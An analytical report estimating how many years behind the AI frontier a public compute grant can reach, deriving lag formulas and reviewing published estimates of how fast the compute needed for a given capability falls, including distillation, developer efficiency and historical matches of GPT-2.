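# How far behind the AI frontier publicly allocated compute can reach

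## How a gap in compute becomes a lag in years

The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union all have programmes that give researchers and start-ups free time on government-run supercomputers for artificial intelligence. A grant provides far less computing than the leading AI companies put into a new model, so a grant-holder is not expected to match their latest work. But better algorithms and data keep lowering the amount of computing that any given capability requires. A grant too small to match the newest models may therefore be enough to repeat what the leaders did some years ago, and the question is how many years.

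A project that spends 800,000 modern AI chip-hours on one model in December 2026 would be 2.2 years behind the frontier by the middle estimate, 1.5 years by the optimistic one and 3.1 by the pessimistic one. The calculation uses the size of the grant, the size and growth rate of the largest training runs, and how fast compute requirements fall. Most of the uncertainty comes from the last of these.

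### Operations and chip-hours

Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts its training data well. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Researchers write these totals in powers of ten, so 5e26 FLOP is a 5 followed by 26 zeros.

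Public programmes award time, usually in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) working for one hour. Converting hours into operations takes the chip's peak speed and the share of that peak that a training run achieves in practice. Nvidia's H100, the chip that most people use as a yardstick, peaks at 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Real runs fall well short, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At 35% of peak:

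989e12 × 0.35 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.25e18 FLOP per GPU-hour

So 800,000 GPU-hours give 1e24 FLOP, which is what a thousand H100s do in a little over a month.

The 35% is an assumption, and there is little evidence to test it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI, which keeps the main public database of training compute, estimates that the model took 2.1e25 FLOP. Together these figures imply that the chips ran at about a third of their peak, but the check is partly circular because Epoch derived its estimate from hardware and duration. For xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, Epoch estimates 5e26 FLOP and 246 million H100-hours, which works out to 2.0e18 FLOP per hour, or 57% of peak. Epoch warns that both numbers rely on vague public statements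 from xAI. A small team on a shared national machine has little reason to expect better than a company with its own cluster, so 35% seems fair for a grant.

At the same 35% utilization, an hour on an A100 gives about 3.9e17 FLOP, a third of the H100 figure, and an hour on one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips gives about 3.1e18, two and a half times the H100 figure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, twice its 16-bit speed, so a team that could train entirely in 8-bit might nearly double its yield. However, no team gets its whole grant into one successful run. The final run is only part of what a developer spends on research, as Epoch AI found for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Each of these corrections can change the available compute by a factor of about two, which matters less than one might expect.

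### Why the same capability gets cheaper

If a new training method reaches a given test score with a fifth of the compute, a developer who adopts it and keeps the same compute budget gets results that would previously have taken five times as much compute. The standard term for this is effective compute, which Epoch AI defines, in a post on software progress in its Gradient Updates newsletter, as the efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute. The gain comes from better data as well as better algorithms, and data may account for most of it.

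The efficiency rate, *a*, is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. If *a* is 10, a result that took 1e26 FLOP last year takes 1e25 now. The Epoch post gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though this is a personal estimate that Epoch does not necessarily share. Other estimates differ widely, so it makes sense to use low, middle and high values of 3, 10 and 60. Using a single rate also assumes that small training runs gain as much from new methods as huge ones. The post gives some reason to doubt this, because certain improvements help more at larger scale. In that case, a grant-holder's rate would be lower than the headline rate.

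*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines how the falling cost of AI performance affects the gap between large and small developers. In its model, chip prices determine how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations yield. Improvements in both have two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given sum buys a better model each year, for the richest developer as well as for everyone else.

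Their illustration has three actors: a company with a huge budget, a smaller company, and an individual. At the start, none of them can train a model with "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large company gets there first, followed by the smaller company and then the individual. By then the large company is well past X, because the same improvements have also applied to its much larger budget.

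The basic model makes three simplifying assumptions, which the paper later relaxes: everyone's spending stays constant, everyone gets the same efficiency improvements, and nobody can use a model that somebody else trained. Constant spending is false for the leaders, whose investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and this widens their lead. Equal access to improvements has also become less true. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023, so new methods now reach outsiders mainly through leaks, job moves and independent rediscovery. A university group on a public machine may have to wait for methods that a company has used for a year. Performance ceilings, however, help small developers catch up. Once classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy, extra compute gave the leaders almost no further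 improvement, and everybody else could match them. The third assumption fails whenever a company releases its trained parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2, because a grant-holder can then download the model instead of training one.

Applying this model to public grants requires one adjustment. Pilz and colleagues measure investment in dollars, so they count cheaper chips as part of efficiency. A grant is a number of hours on a particular machine, so cheaper or faster chips help its holder only when the programme buys them. Better hardware therefore counts as growth in the grant, and *a* covers only algorithms and data.

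### How large the largest runs are

Epoch's figures for the frontier begin, for present purposes, with GPT-4 at about 2e25 FLOP. xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model in Epoch's data above 1e26, Epoch AI reports, and its estimate is 4.6e26. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, a date that TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025) confirms. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at roughly 5e26 FLOP and the growth of frontier language-model training at about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from four to six. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave the same fivefold rate in November 2026. That is enough to draw a line:

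C_f(t) = 5e26 × 5^(years since July 2025)

C_f stands for frontier compute and the 5 for its yearly growth factor, *g*.

These estimates vary in quality. Epoch grades its Grok 3 figure as high-precision and its GPT-4 figure as low-precision. For several other models it infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute. The largest training run also need not produce the most capable model. Epoch's estimates for two other leading models of early 2025 are much lower than the Grok figures, at 6.4e25 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and, speculatively, 1.5e26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A line anchored on Grok 4 is therefore probably somewhat high and overstates the lag a little.

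Little public data exists on the compute used to train frontier models in 2026. Most developers treat training compute as proprietary (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 topped Epoch's capability index in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), yet that autumn Epoch's summary of its compute data still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as its largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs, but Axios reported no FLOP figure in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

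Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101*, has since relayed a New York Times count of "nearly an octillion" calculations for Astra, or just under 1e27. The count is plausible. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* identifies the chips as Blackwells, and 100,000 of those at 35% of peak would need a bit over four months. But the fivefold growth line gives about 3.3e27 for September 2026, more than three times as much. Perhaps growth has slowed since Grok 4, or a larger run has gone unreported. The lag of a typical grant is the same in either case.

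### Deriving the lag

Take a capability that the leaders first reached at date *s*, with compute C_f(s). Requirements fall by a factor of *a* each year, so by a later date *t* the same capability needs

C_f(s) / a^(t−s)

A grant that supplies compute C_p can reproduce the capability once this quantity has fallen to C_p. The most recent capability within reach is the one for which the two are exactly equal. Write L for the lag, t−s. Frontier compute grows by *g* a year, so the leaders were using C_f(t) / g^L at the earlier date, and the condition becomes

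C_f(t) / (g^L × a^L) = C_p

Taking logarithms and solving for L gives

**L = ln(C_f(t) / C_p) / (ln a + ln g)**

The numerator is the present gap in compute. The denominator is how quickly that gap closes as one looks further back. It has two parts because older capabilities took less compute to begin with, and the compute needed to reproduce them has had longer to fall. With *a* at 10 and *g* at 5, each extra year of age cuts the compute requirement fiftyfold.

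The line gives frontier compute of about 4.9e27 FLOP for December 2026, 17 months after Grok 4. That is 4,900 times a grant of 1e24 FLOP. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4,900 (8.5) by that of 50 (3.9) gives a lag of 2.2 years.

| Efficiency rate *a* | Compute needed in December 2026 to match Grok 4 | Lag for a 1e24 FLOP grant | Frontier that the grant matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1e26 | 3.1 years | late 2023 |
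| 10 | 1.9e25 | 2.2 years | October 2024 |
| 60 | 1.5e24 | 1.5 years | June 2025 |

Secrecy about the compute used for 2026 models has little effect on the estimated lag, as the second column shows. At a rate of 10, matching Grok 4 in December 2026 still takes 19 times the grant, so the grant-holder can match only frontier models from before July 2025. How far before depends on how much compute the leaders were using in 2024 and early 2025, for which estimates exist. Going back nine months from Grok 4 divides the requirement by 19, and adding the 17 months since its launch gives a lag of 2.2 years. The size of the newest models doesn't affect this result, or any lag longer than the time since July 2025.

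The shortcut formula can mislead here. Using the Astra figure of 1e27 FLOP and keeping *g* at 5 gives a lag of 1.8 years, but those values imply that the frontier in July 2025 was about 1e26 FLOP, a fifth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. If growth has slowed, the lag should be counted back from the last well-documented model, which again gives 2.2 years. This method has a limit, though. At a rate of 60, any grant above about 1.5e24 FLOP, or 1.2 million GPU-hours, could already match Grok 4, and its lag would then depend on numbers that the developers have not published.

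The lag depends on the logarithm of the compute gap, so errors in the compute estimates change it little. At the middle rate, doubling the grant shortens the lag by about two months, as does halving the estimate of frontier compute. A tenfold larger grant shortens it by seven months. Uncertainties about utilisation, number formats and failed runs add up to a few months. The growth rate also has little effect, since with Grok 4 fixed as the anchor, values of *g* from 4 to 6 leave the middle lag between 2.1 and 2.2 years. The efficiency rate has the largest effect, and varying it moves the lag from three years to one and a half.

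The high rate is also doubtful over longer spans. If requirements had fallen sixtyfold every year since March 2023, a GPT-4-level model would now take under four GPU-hours to train, which I doubt anyone believes. A rate that fast could hold for a year or so after a new kind of model appears, while developers are still finding the obvious savings, so it is safest to treat the 1.5-year figure as applying only to such periods.

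### Waiting for today's frontier

The lag looks backwards from a grant to the most recent frontier capability it can match. A government worried about a dangerous capability that has just appeared wants to look forwards: how long until somebody could train the same thing on a grant? Call this time the arrival delay, D. The capability appears at date *s* and needs C_f(s) at that moment. After D years it needs C_f(s) / a^D. Over the same period the grant itself may grow, by a factor *p* each year, to C_p(s) × p^D. Setting the two equal gives

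**D = ln(C_f(s) / C_p(s)) / (ln a + ln p)**

The arrival delay has the same numerator as the lag, but its denominator is *p* instead of *g*. The two are therefore equal only when grants grow as fast as the largest training runs. If grants grow more slowly, the arrival delay is longer.

The wait is much longer than the lag if the grant stays flat at 1e24, so that *p* is 1 and its logarithm is zero. At an efficiency rate of 10, a capability at the December 2026 frontier, taken from the fivefold line, arrives after 3.7 years, against a lag of 2.2 years. At a rate of 3 the wait is 7.7 years, and at 60 it is 2.1. The wait and the lag are both correct, and they differ because the frontier keeps moving while the grant stays flat. At a rate of 10, the lag has grown to 3.7 years by the time the capability arrives in 2030. If the grant grew fivefold a year, the wait at that rate would be 2.2 years.

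Unlike the lag, the arrival delay for a brand-new capability depends on the undisclosed figures, because it starts from the compute the leaders used. If the frontier of late 2026 is Astra's 1e27, the middle estimate of the wait drops from 3.7 years to 3.0. The calculation is firmer for a capability that first appeared in a model with a public compute estimate. With a flat 1e24 grant, Grok 4's level of performance would be reachable in early 2031 at a rate of 3, spring 2028 at 10, and January 2027 at 60.

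Heim and Pilz call this interval a "critical period" in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. It runs from when a leading developer finds a capability to when many less wealthy groups can reproduce it. Heim and Pilz want governments and companies to use this time for testing, warning and building defences. The formula gives the length of the period for actors who can get the capability only by training a model with public compute.

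## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, reports that published estimates of the efficiency rate run from 3 to 60 a year. The low and high values of *a* come from that range. No other input affects the lag as much as this rate. Researchers who looked at many of the same models reached estimates twentyfold apart, partly because the data are thin and partly because they measured different things and called all of them algorithmic progress.

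A grant-holder needs catch-up progress, the fall in compute required to repeat something already done. Frontier progress is the extra capability that better methods give the leaders on a fixed amount of compute. Catching up is easier because the follower knows the goal is reachable, often knows roughly how the leader got there, and may be able to train on data produced by the leader's model. Catch-up progress is also easier to measure, because release dates, test scores and compute estimates are enough. Measuring frontier progress depends on guessing what an old method would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave it.

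### The long record, 2012 to 2023

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024), which used data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a statistical model in which methods improve at a steady exponential rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the result: the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3), which most people round to 3.

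This figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering, and which has produced much of the progress since 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives 2 to 6 times a year, based on a 2024 study, but that number is now mostly of historical interest. The estimate also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date, which Ho has since called clearly false. Parker Whitfill of MIT argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI's newsletter acknowledges that this criticism is potentially devastating.

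Other methods give similar estimates. The compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, halved about every nine months, a 2.5-fold fall each year. The price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell by a factor of 3.2 a year after an adjustment for cheaper hardware. A third estimate uses the time horizon defined by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures how much extra compute lengthens the time horizon among models that share the same methods, and combines this with a theory of how compute contributes to research to derive a factor of about 3.5 a year.

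*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay of February 2026, argues that this agreement is a coincidence. On this view, running costs fall because developers keep distilling ever better large models into small ones, which says little about training a model from scratch, while much of the training figure comes from effects of scale. The essay puts the gain from learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Its author admits to having no experience of training such models, but experiments discussed below support the point about scale.

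### Putting every benchmark on one scale

Models soon reach the top score on any given test, so few tests give comparable scores over a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, and estimated capabilities and difficulties from 1,324 scores. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5, from 2025, is at 2.65.

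They then split capability into a part due to compute and a part due to methods:

C = k ln F + b

Here F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the different sizes within a generation were trained with the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same rise from compute alone would have required multiplying training compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. So the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about sixfold a year.

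The estimate's accuracy depends on k. The first Llama generation implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5 a year, Llama 2 implies 4 and Llama 3.1 implies 20. Including statistical error, the range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure, though they found no good reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best methods for their compute, instead of the most capable models, they got a factor of about 9 a year, with a range of 3 to 40. That estimate is closer to a grant-holder's situation, since a small team would copy the most efficient training method it could find. They also excluded models they knew to be distilled, so both estimates describe developers who train without much help from a stronger model.

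### Fitting a line through the cheapest models

A more direct method needs no theory of how compute turns into capability. An analyst picks a capability level, such as a score of 30 on some index, and lists the release date and training compute of every model that reaches it. The analyst keeps only the models that used less compute than every earlier model on the list, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The slope gives the yearly fall in compute for that level. The analyst then repeats this at other levels and combines the slopes.

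Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates how fast the compute needed for a given capability fell among models from 2023 to 2025. It uses compute estimates from Epoch and scores from the Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks and is run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The median estimate was a 16-fold fall per year. A mean that gave more weight to the capability levels Scher trusted more was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. For the following year he expected a smaller fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, because he also gave some credence to the older literature.

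The slopes vary widely with the score. At a score of 20, the compute needed falls by a factor of 8.6 a year, based on eight record-holders over 28 months. The factor is 210 at a score of 25 and 30,000 at 45, but only 2.1 at 50, where it comes from two models released five weeks apart. Grok 3 accounts for part of the 30,000. It was the first model in the data to pass 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. Grok 3 had used a very large amount of compute for its capability, so the drop doesn't reflect a tenfold improvement in algorithms within a week. Without Grok 3, the factor at 45 is still more than 3,000 a year.

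Two of Alibaba's Qwen models make a cleaner comparison. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6e24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took 7.8e23 FLOP, and did better on the index. That is an elevenfold fall, equivalent to about 47-fold a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before answering, and Scher estimates that running it on the index cost about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older one. Some of the compute saved in training was therefore offset by compute used to answer, though the two base models scored about the same without the reasoning.

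### Shah's objections and two forecasts

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, challenged the result in the comments under Scher's post. He suspected that it came mostly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, for which Meta and xAI had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without those two models. The median stayed at 16, and the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44. Shah withdrew the claim, but noted that this was a large drop for two models to cause and said he preferred the median.

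His point still holds after the rerun. Catching up with Grok or Llama may be much faster than catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, and a single average describes neither case. This affects the lag because the frontier line starts from Grok 4. If xAI used more compute on Grok 4 than the result required, the first drop in required compute after July 2025 was steeper than later ones.

Shah also thought the method was unreliable because its slopes varied so widely. One reaches a factor of 2.65e16 a year when less certain compute estimates are included. Scher agreed that no particular number deserved much confidence, but said that even the lower results were mostly above the factor of 3 a year he had believed before. Shah then objected that developers increasingly train towards popular tests, and that test questions leak into training data over time, so newer models look better than they are.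 Scher agreed that this was a real limitation.

Shah and Scher disagreed most about reasoning models. Shah argued that training compute used to be a fair proxy for the resources a capability requires, but stops being one when a model needs many times more compute for each answer. Scher thought the cost of running a model was too small to matter for the dangers he had in mind, and cited a study in which a working cyber exploit cost about $24. Shah replied that running costs do matter for the hardest tasks a model can do. A grant-holder who has to run the finished model on the same allocation is closer to the situation Shah described. Shah still agreed that 3 times a year is too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

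DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8e24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that by the same date in 2026 some model would reach 65 with about 1.9e23 FLOP, with an 80% interval from 1.9e22 to 1.9e24. Shah predicted about 3e23, with an interval from 6e22 to 1e24. Their forecasts imply that the compute needed would fall by factors of about 20 and 13 in a year, which are much closer than their argument would suggest, although Shah added that this measure would overstate what he means by catch-up progress.

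The forecast date has passed, but the forecasts cannot be checked against the published table. Artificial Analysis moved the index to version 4.3 in September 2026, and no model reaches 65 on the current scale. The leading model at the end of that month, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. Checking the forecasts would require running the small models of 2026 on the 2025 version of the index and finding out how much compute each took.

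Anson Ho weighed much of the same evidence for Epoch's newsletter in 2026. His best guess, which this report uses as its middle value, was that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year. The published estimates he found ranged from 1.1 to 300, and he trusted none of them individually. He was persuaded that the requirement falls severalfold each year because methods with different assumptions all allowed for that rate.

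| Estimate | Basis | Fall in compute per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 231 models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons | 3.5 | not given |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 models on one scale, known distilled models excluded | 6 | 1–50 (range) |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | personal judgement, all training compute | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
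| MIRI, median | cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16 | see text |
| MIRI, weighted mean | same | 57 | see text |
| MIRI, Scher's expectation | personal judgement | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |

### Record-holders and ordinary developers

A trend line through the models that reach a given capability with the least compute follows the best team at each date, and a university group or start-up on a public machine will seldom be that team. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separates what the whole field learned from what particular companies knew. It uses the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It explains each score by the model's compute, release period and developer, and attributes the remainder to the individual model.

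Progress common to the whole field came to a factor of 7.5 over the whole window. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 19 months apart, so this is a factor of roughly 3.5 a year, close to the old pre-training figure. The least compute needed for a score of 15%, after a correction for guessing, fell much faster, dropping 50-fold among the ten major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. If those falls took about two years, they come to factors of roughly 7 and 90 a year. The same dataset therefore supports a yearly factor of 3.5, 7 or 90, depending on whether one follows the field, the best large company or the single most efficient model from any developer. Errors in compute estimates and training aimed at the test distort extreme records the most.

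Developers differed widely in how much performance they got from a given amount of compute. Relative to small developers, DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient and Microsoft about 60 times. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Even experienced companies evidently get very uneven results, so a grant-holder with compute for one serious attempt cannot count on an efficient model.

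Efficiency mattered much less at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the top models' performance to compute. Compute rose almost 5,000-fold between the best model of their first period and the best of their last, far more than the 7.5-fold gain in efficiency.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, report less encouraging results for small budgets. They used several thousand open-weight models to estimate the best score, defined as the 98th percentile, that developers reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. For 1e24 FLOP, the size of the example grant, their estimates are 42% on GPQA, 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on the hardest level of a mathematics test. On four of their six benchmarks, this upper limit barely changed between mid-2024 and early 2025, and later models up to March 2026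 mostly scored below it. The limit did rise in mathematics, but mainly for models with a lot of compute.

Taken literally, this puts the efficiency rate for small budgets near 1 on tests that reward knowledge. This conflicts with the 7.5-fold gain less than it seems to, because Mertens and colleagues compare against models from 2023, whereas Zhang and colleagues fit their first limit to everything released up to mid-2024, by which time a few excellent teams may already have set it. Ordinary developers can also improve while the upper limit stays the same. Still, I expect capabilities that depend on knowing many facts to become achievable with a compute grant more slowly than those that depend on skill. Among models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest mathematics over the period of the data, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

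### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether small training runs gain as much from better methods as huge ones do. They built small Transformers and removed the improvements of recent years one at a time, measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same result. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Adding generous allowances from the literature for better data, better ways of cutting text into units, and mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parts at a time, brought the total to about 76. The 2024 estimate for the same years was 22,000.

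Most of the missing gain depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the difficulty of the target, from a factor of 7.9 for an easy one to 29 for a harder one. They extrapolated this to about 1.3e22 FLOP, the compute typical of notable models in 2023, and got a factor of 352. The Chinchilla scaling law, which corrected the balance between model size and training data in 2022, helped large runs more than small ones and added a factor of 3.7. In total they could account for a factor of 3,360 out of the 22,000, or 2.1 times a year, and 88% of that (on a logarithmic scale) came from the two scale-dependent changes.

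The largest LSTM runs used under 1e17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the level the study draws conclusions about, so the extrapolation is long. The study also did not test the effect of data, and it stops in 2023. However, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a separate set of small experiments. Improvements that work at any scale, such as better ways of encoding word positions, gave up to 3.5 times the effective compute, while methods suited to large models made the smallest models worse.

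A grant of 1e24 FLOP is about 77 times the 2023 compute level at which Gundlach and colleagues find the full benefit of the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, so its holder gets essentially all of that benefit. A grant of 10,000 GPU-hours, or 1.25e22 FLOP, is about at that level. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that mixture-of-experts designs help most above about 1e23 FLOP, which the larger grant also exceeds.

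However, a team that already uses Transformers cannot get these gains again. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate depends heavily on the baseline. A modern mixture-of-experts model seems to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, and not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. Grant-holders need further progress that works at the scale of their grants. A future method whose advantage begins at 1e26 FLOP would be useless to them, even if its inventors published every detail.

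*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents, as an extreme case, a model in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. With compute held fixed, capability eventually stops improving. If the world worked like that, the arrival delay for some capabilities would be infinite, because the compute they require would stop falling before it reached the size of the grant. The paper also suggests that people facing a permanent shortage of compute might get better at small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

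### Better data and stronger teachers

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the newer model's methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two networks have a lot in common. Epoch AI's newsletter takes this as a reason to look beyond algorithms for the source of the gains. The researcher Beren Millidge has made the strongest case that the source is data, pointing out that developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks the developers care about. Leading companies now spend billions of dollars on data.

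The compute saved by better data is hard to estimate. In a comparison of training datasets cited by Gundlach and colleagues, its own collection has a claimed tenfold gain, but most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another. The sceptical essay discusses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less than GPT-2 cost seven years earlier. The essay's rough breakdown is a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering optimisations and 8 for better data. Excluding hardware leaves a factor of 100 over seven years, or about 1.9 a year, for a run of only 24 GPU-hours. This is one case with a guessed breakdown. Whatever the gain from better data, a grant-holder can use filtered public text as easily as anyone else.

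Distillation can reduce the compute needed by far more. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on what the stronger model learned without repeating its training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT model with about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. That is about a thirtyfold reduction, equal to a year and a half of progress if the compute needed falls tenfold a year.

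A distilled model's compute total leaves out its teacher's compute, so estimates of *a* depend heavily on whether they include distilled models. Ho and colleagues excluded them where they could and got 6. Scher included them, arguing that followers will use whatever models exist, and got 16 to 60. For catch-up progress, I think Scher is right to include them, but the higher rate is available only to someone with a suitable teacher. If an open-weight model already has the capability, a grant-holder can distil from it or simply use it. If the capability exists only inside a company that restricts access to its model, the grant-holder has to train without a teacher, and a rate between 3 and 10 seems more realistic than a higher one.

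### What a less efficient team pays

Suppose a grant-holder needs *k* times as much compute as the best team of the day to reach the same result. The grant is then worth only C_p / k, and putting this into the lag formula adds a separate term:

**extra lag = ln k / (ln a + ln g)**

At the middle rate, a tenfold handicap adds about 0.6 years (ln 10 / ln 50), which puts the example grant of 1e24 FLOP 2.8 years behind the frontier instead of 2.2. The table gives the extra years for other cases, assuming the frontier grows fivefold a year.

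| Efficiency rate *a* | 3 times less efficient | 10 times | 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Ten is a reasonable guess for *k*. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, small developers trailed the major ones by factors between about 2 and 60, with a midpoint of about 12 on a logarithmic scale. A delay in learning new methods has the same kind of effect. If a university group uses last year's methods while compute requirements fall tenfold a year, its handicap is exactly ten. Its lag then grows by 0.6 years rather than a full year, because slightly older frontier models were also trained with less compute.

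The baseline for *k* has to match the rate. If the rate comes from the models that needed the least compute, *k* should be measured against the most efficient team. If it is a field-wide rate like 3.5, *k* should be measured against the company that first reached the capability, which may not have been efficient. Mertens and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, the best model in the last period of their data, used its compute poorly by OpenAI's own standards. Compared with a company in that position, a careful small team might have little or no handicap.

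A handicap adds more to the arrival delay than to the lag. With a flat grant, a k-fold handicap adds ln k / ln a years to the delay, where a is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. For a tenfold handicap, that is 2.1 years when a = 3, one year when a = 10, and a little under seven months when a = 60.

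## Past frontier models matched on smaller budgets

Comparing pairs of models, as with the two Qwens, gives a yearly rate without a fitted trend, and this also works for former frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) were all later matched by models whose compute is public or easy to estimate. The compute needed to match them fell by a factor of between 1.6 and about 6 per year. These rates are all below the middle value of 10, although some are minimums because the later model outperformed the earlier one.

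Most of the compute figures for these models rest on the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation includes only the parameters active for each token.

### GPT-2

OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. At $8 an hour per TPU, that cost about $43,000, according to a note by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, that Willison (2026) quotes. In 2024, Karpathy retrained GPT-2 for $672 with llm.c. In January 2026 his next project, *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), produced the $73 match mentioned earlier, scoring slightly above the original on CORE, a set of 22 tests, after 3.04 hours on eight H100s. By March, training took 2.02 hours and cost $48. Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT*, a software vendor's blog post,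 gives a later record of 1.65 hours, or 13 GPU-hours.

The fall in cost mixes better algorithms with better chips, so it helps to count operations instead. Karpathy puts the nanochat run at about 4e19 FLOP, which fits the three-hour version. The original is less certain, because OpenAI never said how many times GPT-2 went over its training text. Karpathy's figure of 100 billion tokens gives 9e20 FLOP. The 600-fold fall in cost then splits into three factors:

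- Nanochat needs about 22 times fewer operations.
- An H100 at $3 an hour offers about 6 times as many peak 16-bit operations per dollar as the TPU did.
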